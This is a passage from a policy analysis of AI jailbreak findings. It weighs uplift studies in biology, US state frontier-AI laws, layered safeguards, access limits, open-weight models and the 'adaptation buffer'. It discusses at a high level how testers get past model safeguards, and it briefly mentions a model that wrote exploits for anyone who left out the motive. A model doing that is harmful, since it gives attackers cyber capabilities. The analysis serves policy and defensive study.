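The same safeguard can therefore help against common crime but do almost nothing against a rare, determined attacker. The November 2024 wording, that safeguards would not reliably stop "determined actors", fits the evidence better than "ineffective" or "huge strides" because it specifies who can get past them.

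In May 2024, UK AISI declined to call any model "safe" or "unsafe", and warned that users might behave in ways its testers had not anticipated. To make that judgement, it would have needed to know who was likely to attack the models and what they could do with the answers, and its safeguard tests measured neither. A critic could still call this evasive, since the public might expect an opinion from a body that had just got four models to answer nearly every harmful question.

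The reported 40-fold improvement should also be read cautiously. An increase in jailbreaking time from minutes to hours does not establish that either system was safe. The UK government stated in December 2025 that the trends report was not "an assessment of real-world AI risks today", but its announcement gave that caveat far less prominence than the improvement.

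## What policies does the finding support?

The finding that testers can jailbreak every model shows that safeguards can fail, but not how much an attacker gains when they do. For the attacker to benefit, the model's answer has to be correct, and the attacker has to understand it, notice any mistakes and then do the work, often with equipment and materials that the model cannot supply. The result also has to be better than the attacker could have managed without the model. UK AISI's later jailbreak tests cover whether the model complies and whether its answers are accurate. Uplift studies cover some of the rest, and two of them seem to disagree.

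### Better plans, but no more finished experiments

In a study the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025, access to models multiplied novices' odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol by 4.7 (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Two months later, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) described a trial in which novices did the laboratory work themselves. Access to models did not significantly change how many finished it.

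Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools, and the other could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

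| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Both results can be true because the British study scored a document and the American trial scored laboratory work. A model can explain a procedure in seconds, but a novice still has to keep cells alive and free of contamination. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show the hand movements. The models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues think novices may lack the knowledge to notice these errors.

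The trial also provides some support for the British result. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and more of them started each task. Models seem to have helped novices plan and begin the work, which is roughly what writing a protocol tests.

The trial was also too small to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with access to the models to finish the core tasks. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

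It is much better evidence against a very large effect. Five people in the internet group finished and 71 did not. If models had multiplied those odds by 4.7, the odds in the other group would have been

(5 ÷ 71) × 4.7 ≈ 0.33,

or about a 25% chance of success. Some 19 people would have finished instead of four. A success rate of 25% would be 3.8 times the internet group's, and the trial's confidence interval for that ratio runs only from 0.24 to 2.62. Most of the planning advantage apparently disappeared in the laboratory, at least for the models of mid-2025.

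The studies conflict more directly over whether heavier use helps. In the British institute's internal laboratory studies, novices who consulted the model more often were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship in the cell-growing task. Participants chose how much to use the models, so the heavier users' diligence could explain the British result as easily as the model's advice could.

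### What a jailbreak would have added

The companies' safety classifiers were switched off for the trial, so its participants resembled attackers who had already got past that layer. This makes it possible to estimate roughly what a jailbreak was worth to a novice. If a share *s* of attackers get past the safeguards, the number of extra successes per 1,000 attackers is

1,000 × *s* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀),

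where *p*₁ is the chance of success with the model and *p*₀ the chance without it. In a later analysis that pooled the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made completing the core tasks 1.32 times as likely. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, that is a gain of 2.1 percentage points. If a universal jailbreak lets everybody through, 21 more people in every 1,000 succeed. If safeguards stop nine attackers in ten, about two more do.

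The estimate is very uncertain. Its interval runs from 0.69, at which the models would have caused 20 failures, to 2.35, at which they would have caused 89 extra successes. Still, compliance rates and red-teaming hours bear only on *s*. A government also needs the other half of the calculation to know whether a jailbreak matters, and for biology this trial is the best public evidence on that half.

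The figures do not describe the making of a weapon. The work was easier than a real project because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let people attempt the tasks separately. But the figures could also understate the risk, because an attacker might be more skilled than these novices and models have improved since August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. Their funders included the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum, which had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over its design.

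Planning an attack and carrying it out are also closer together in computer security, where an AI agent can do both. A jailbroken model that runs code does not depend on the attacker's hands-on skill.

People have drawn at least six policies from the finding that safeguards fail. None follows from the finding alone.

### Independent testing by law

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued for independent checks in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It said California's new AI law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depended on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a similar case in Britain.

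Outsiders have found many jailbreaks that developers missed, which supports having people outside the company test its models. *AI safety is not a model property*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024, also argues for outside testing on the basis of incentives. A company that finds a jailbreak can fix it and avoid bad publicity. But if it discovers that its model could help run a hacking campaign through requests that all look innocent, it may have no fix, and would then be knowingly releasing a model that people can use for attacks. The company is therefore better off not looking for such risks, so outsiders should look for them instead.

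A legal duty to test is useful only if the result can change what a company does. Since every model eventually fails, somebody has to decide how much resistance is enough. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, opposed compulsory audits in Illinois because private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The complaint is fair as long as no public standard exists, which is a reason to write one.

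### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced models, and all three let the company set the standard. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the framework to describe how the company applies mitigations, reviews their adequacy before releasing a model, and uses third parties to assess their effectiveness. The company must also publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. It may not make materially false statements about any of this.

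The California law sets no minimum strength for safeguards. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required reasonable safeguards subject to third-party auditing, according to another Assembly analysis.

New York's RAISE Act became weaker before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described a version that required an annual independent audit. The final version omits the audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and its duties are now close to California's.

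Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual audits by independent third parties. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), companies must publish a summary of each audit and share the results with the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing.

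| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework describing mitigations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside assessment of whether mitigations work | Company describes its approach | Company describes its approach | Company describes its approach |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages from January 2027 |

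The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company keeps its own promises. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes the act as requiring an audit of compliance with the act's section on frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor assesses the company's internal controls and must have technical expertise in the safety of AI models. Neither account mentions a duty to test the safeguards by attacking them. If a company's framework accepts safeguards that an expert can break in three hours, and its safeguards last three and a half, the auditor could report full compliance.

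New York's penalties could encourage companies to promise weaker safeguards, because they can be fined for failing to follow their own frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The definitions in New York's final amendment, in the Assembly text published by the New York State Senate, also limit how far the law covers jailbreaks. They have three effects:

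- "Catastrophic risk" includes expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, but not information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This writes a test of marginal risk into law. Because other foundation models do not count as sources, a company cannot excuse a jailbreak by pointing to an unprotected rival.
- Cyberattacks count only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A hacker who jailbreaks a model and directs each step himself may fall outside the definition.
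- A jailbreak is not in itself a "critical safety incident". The company has to report one only if it leads to something else on the list, such as a catastrophe.

### More layers and faster repairs

The International AI Safety Report came close to recommending more layers of safeguards and faster fixes, and the UK AI Security Institute credits both for the progress in safeguarding against biological misuse.

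The case for layers assumes that they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model's refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, all three miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or ten attacks in 10,000. If the same disguise fools all three, they miss 1,000. Universal jailbreaks that get through a whole system suggest that real layers are often fooled together. Repairs have a similar condition attached, since they help only if the company finds a jailbreak before many people have copied it, and only if it runs the model itself.

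Monitoring accounts over time may avoid some of this. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it technically far easier than building safety into a model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each as it arrives. They also noted in 2024 that developers published too little for anyone to know how well monitoring worked.

Their essay contains a more basic objection to relying on layers, which is that some misuse needs no jailbreak. A phishing email, which tricks somebody into opening a harmful link, may be ordinary apart from the website it leads to, which the model never sees. To refuse all phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails. Similarly, most of what a would-be bioterrorist might ask concerns biology in general. Adding more filters does not supply the missing context, and stricter filters turn away more honest users. The same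 problem arose with GLM-5.2, which would develop exploits for anyone who left out the motive.

### Limiting access to capable models

If safeguards cannot be trusted, a government or company could disregard them and decide who may use a model based on its capabilities. President Biden's 2023 order classified models by capability but did not restrict access to them. British officials had raised the possibility of restrictions before the Bletchley summit.

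Companies have since adopted a version of the idea. WTOP News reported that Representative Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, cited Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had considered too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own rules. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. The version for everyone else refuses advanced cyber requests.

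This kind of restricted release still depends partly on safeguards. If the public version is the same model with stricter refusals and filters, someone who jailbreaks it may reach the functions OpenAI reserved for its testers. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests. Withholding the whole model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, avoids this problem but gives up the model's harmless uses.

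Restricting access also requires a company to pick the right people. Vetting takes time, and a criminal may steal a trusted user's account. In computer security, the main drawback is that defenders need the same tools as attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the field has generally concluded it is better for everyone to have offensive capabilities than for only attackers to have them. A small hospital is unlikely to be among the first trusted testers, but it has to defend itself once criminals get a comparable model elsewhere. Access limits are therefore easier to justify for help with pathogens, which few people need, than for help with finding software flaws.

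### Restricting open weights

Some AI safety advocates want to restrict the release of open-weight models. Their best argument is that a release cannot be undone. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released one model through BitTorrent. No single party controls that file-sharing system, so no website could have withdrawn the model.

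The consultation that Biden had ordered drew 332 comments and led to a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The agency considered restricting open models, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, concluding that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

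NTIA planned to collect evidence, evaluate it and act if necessary. Officials would measure how long open models took to match the leading closed ones, set thresholds in advance, and compel audits and disclosures where appropriate. The agency's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* leaves open the option of restricting certain classes of model later.

The finding that every model can be jailbroken is a poor argument for restricting open-weight models. If closed models are also easy to jailbreak, publishing the weights of an equally capable model gives an attacker little extra. Narayanan and Kapoor made roughly this point when they wrote that open and closed releases might not differ much in safety. The case for restriction depends on closed models' safeguards withholding something valuable from attackers, so it gets stronger as those safeguards improve. It was doubtful that they withheld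 much in spring 2024, when basic jailbreaks worked on every model UK AISI reported on. It became more plausible in 2025 for biology, where experts took hours to jailbreak the best closed systems.

The evidence also differed by type of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that, under the marginal-risk framework described earlier, which they had helped develop, open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities but substantial risk in making sexual images of people without their consent. A single judgement about all open models would have been wrong for one of these uses. Their conclusion about software now looks weaker, given what the British and American testers found Kimi K3 could do in July 2026.

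NTIA acknowledged that, without better research and monitoring, evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after somebody had developed or released a dangerous model. Officials would not be able to recall copies of a released model. But an American restriction would not have stopped a company in China from publishing Kimi K3. The agency's recommendation was reasonable on the evidence of July 2024, provided that officials did the monitoring and were ready to act quickly on what they found.

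### Guarding the later steps

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted most defences against misuse to be outside the model, where attackers use its output. For example, email scanners and lists of dangerous websites have improved over decades and work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Biden's executive order had encouraged, could be a similar defence against biological weapons.

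This works only if attackers must pass through a step that somebody can watch. Biological attacks have such steps because they require physical materials, though a screening rule that applies only to researchers with federal grants would let other buyers look for a supplier who does not screen. Computer attacks have fewer such steps. The victim's own network is usually the last place to stop them, and many organisations are slow to fix known flaws.

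The laboratory trial supports part of the argument. Few novices in either group finished the core tasks, so practical work remained a serious barrier even with unfiltered models. But Narayanan and Kapoor had listed keeping cells alive among the hard parts for a bioterrorist, and more than half of the trial's internet-only group managed to grow them, which also surprised Hong and colleagues. Growing cells was also the task in which models seemed to help most. A defence that relies on a step being hard could fail if that step turns out to be easy, so the difficulty of each step should be measured. The trial supplied the materials, so it could not measure how much having to buy them would hinder an attacker.

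*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and objected to any blanket rule against either. Narayanan and Kapoor do not quite propose such a rule. They accept that models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, and they say that red-teaming and refusal training have some use. The remaining disagreement is largely about how to divide effort between the model and the system or setting around it.

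Cost is a harder problem for their position. They admit that defences outside the model impose "a great cost on the rest of society", while developers keep the profits. A bank that buys better email scanners, for example, pays to control a risk that an AI company helped create. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of that cost, but see no legal way to make them do so.

### Buying time

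The last of the six arguments is that safeguards are useful even though they will eventually fail. The UK AI Security Institute observes that the cost of developing a model with any given capability has fallen quickly, so more developers can afford to build one, and some will not protect it. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can still delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and easy to obtain. During this delay, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer", people can use the capability for good purposes, governments can strengthen their rules, and society can prepare.

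This fits the evidence better than a demand for safeguards that nobody can break, since a safeguard that lasts for some months has done its job if somebody uses the months. It also puts a limit on what stronger safeguards can achieve. If *J* is the time until an effective jailbreak becomes widely available and *O* the time until people can download a comparable model without safeguards, the buffer lasts for

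*B* = min(*J*, *O*).

Suppose open models are six months behind on a particular capability, the middle of UK AISI's estimate for late 2025. If a jailbreak spreads after two months, the safeguards have bought two months, and making them last three months longer would extend that to five. But safeguards that last two years still provide only six months of protection, because after that attackers will download the open model. Any further delay can come only from slowing the release of comparable open models, so the value of strong safeguards depends partly on the debate over open weights.

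A few months may be enough for a software company to repair flaws that a new model has found in its products. The White House's 2026 order relies on a similar idea when it invites developers to give operators of critical infrastructure early access. But a few months is a short time to improve a country's pandemic defences or pass a law. Illinois will begin its audits almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. If open models lag closed ones by eight months or less, they could by then have overtaken even the best closed models released eight months after the signing.
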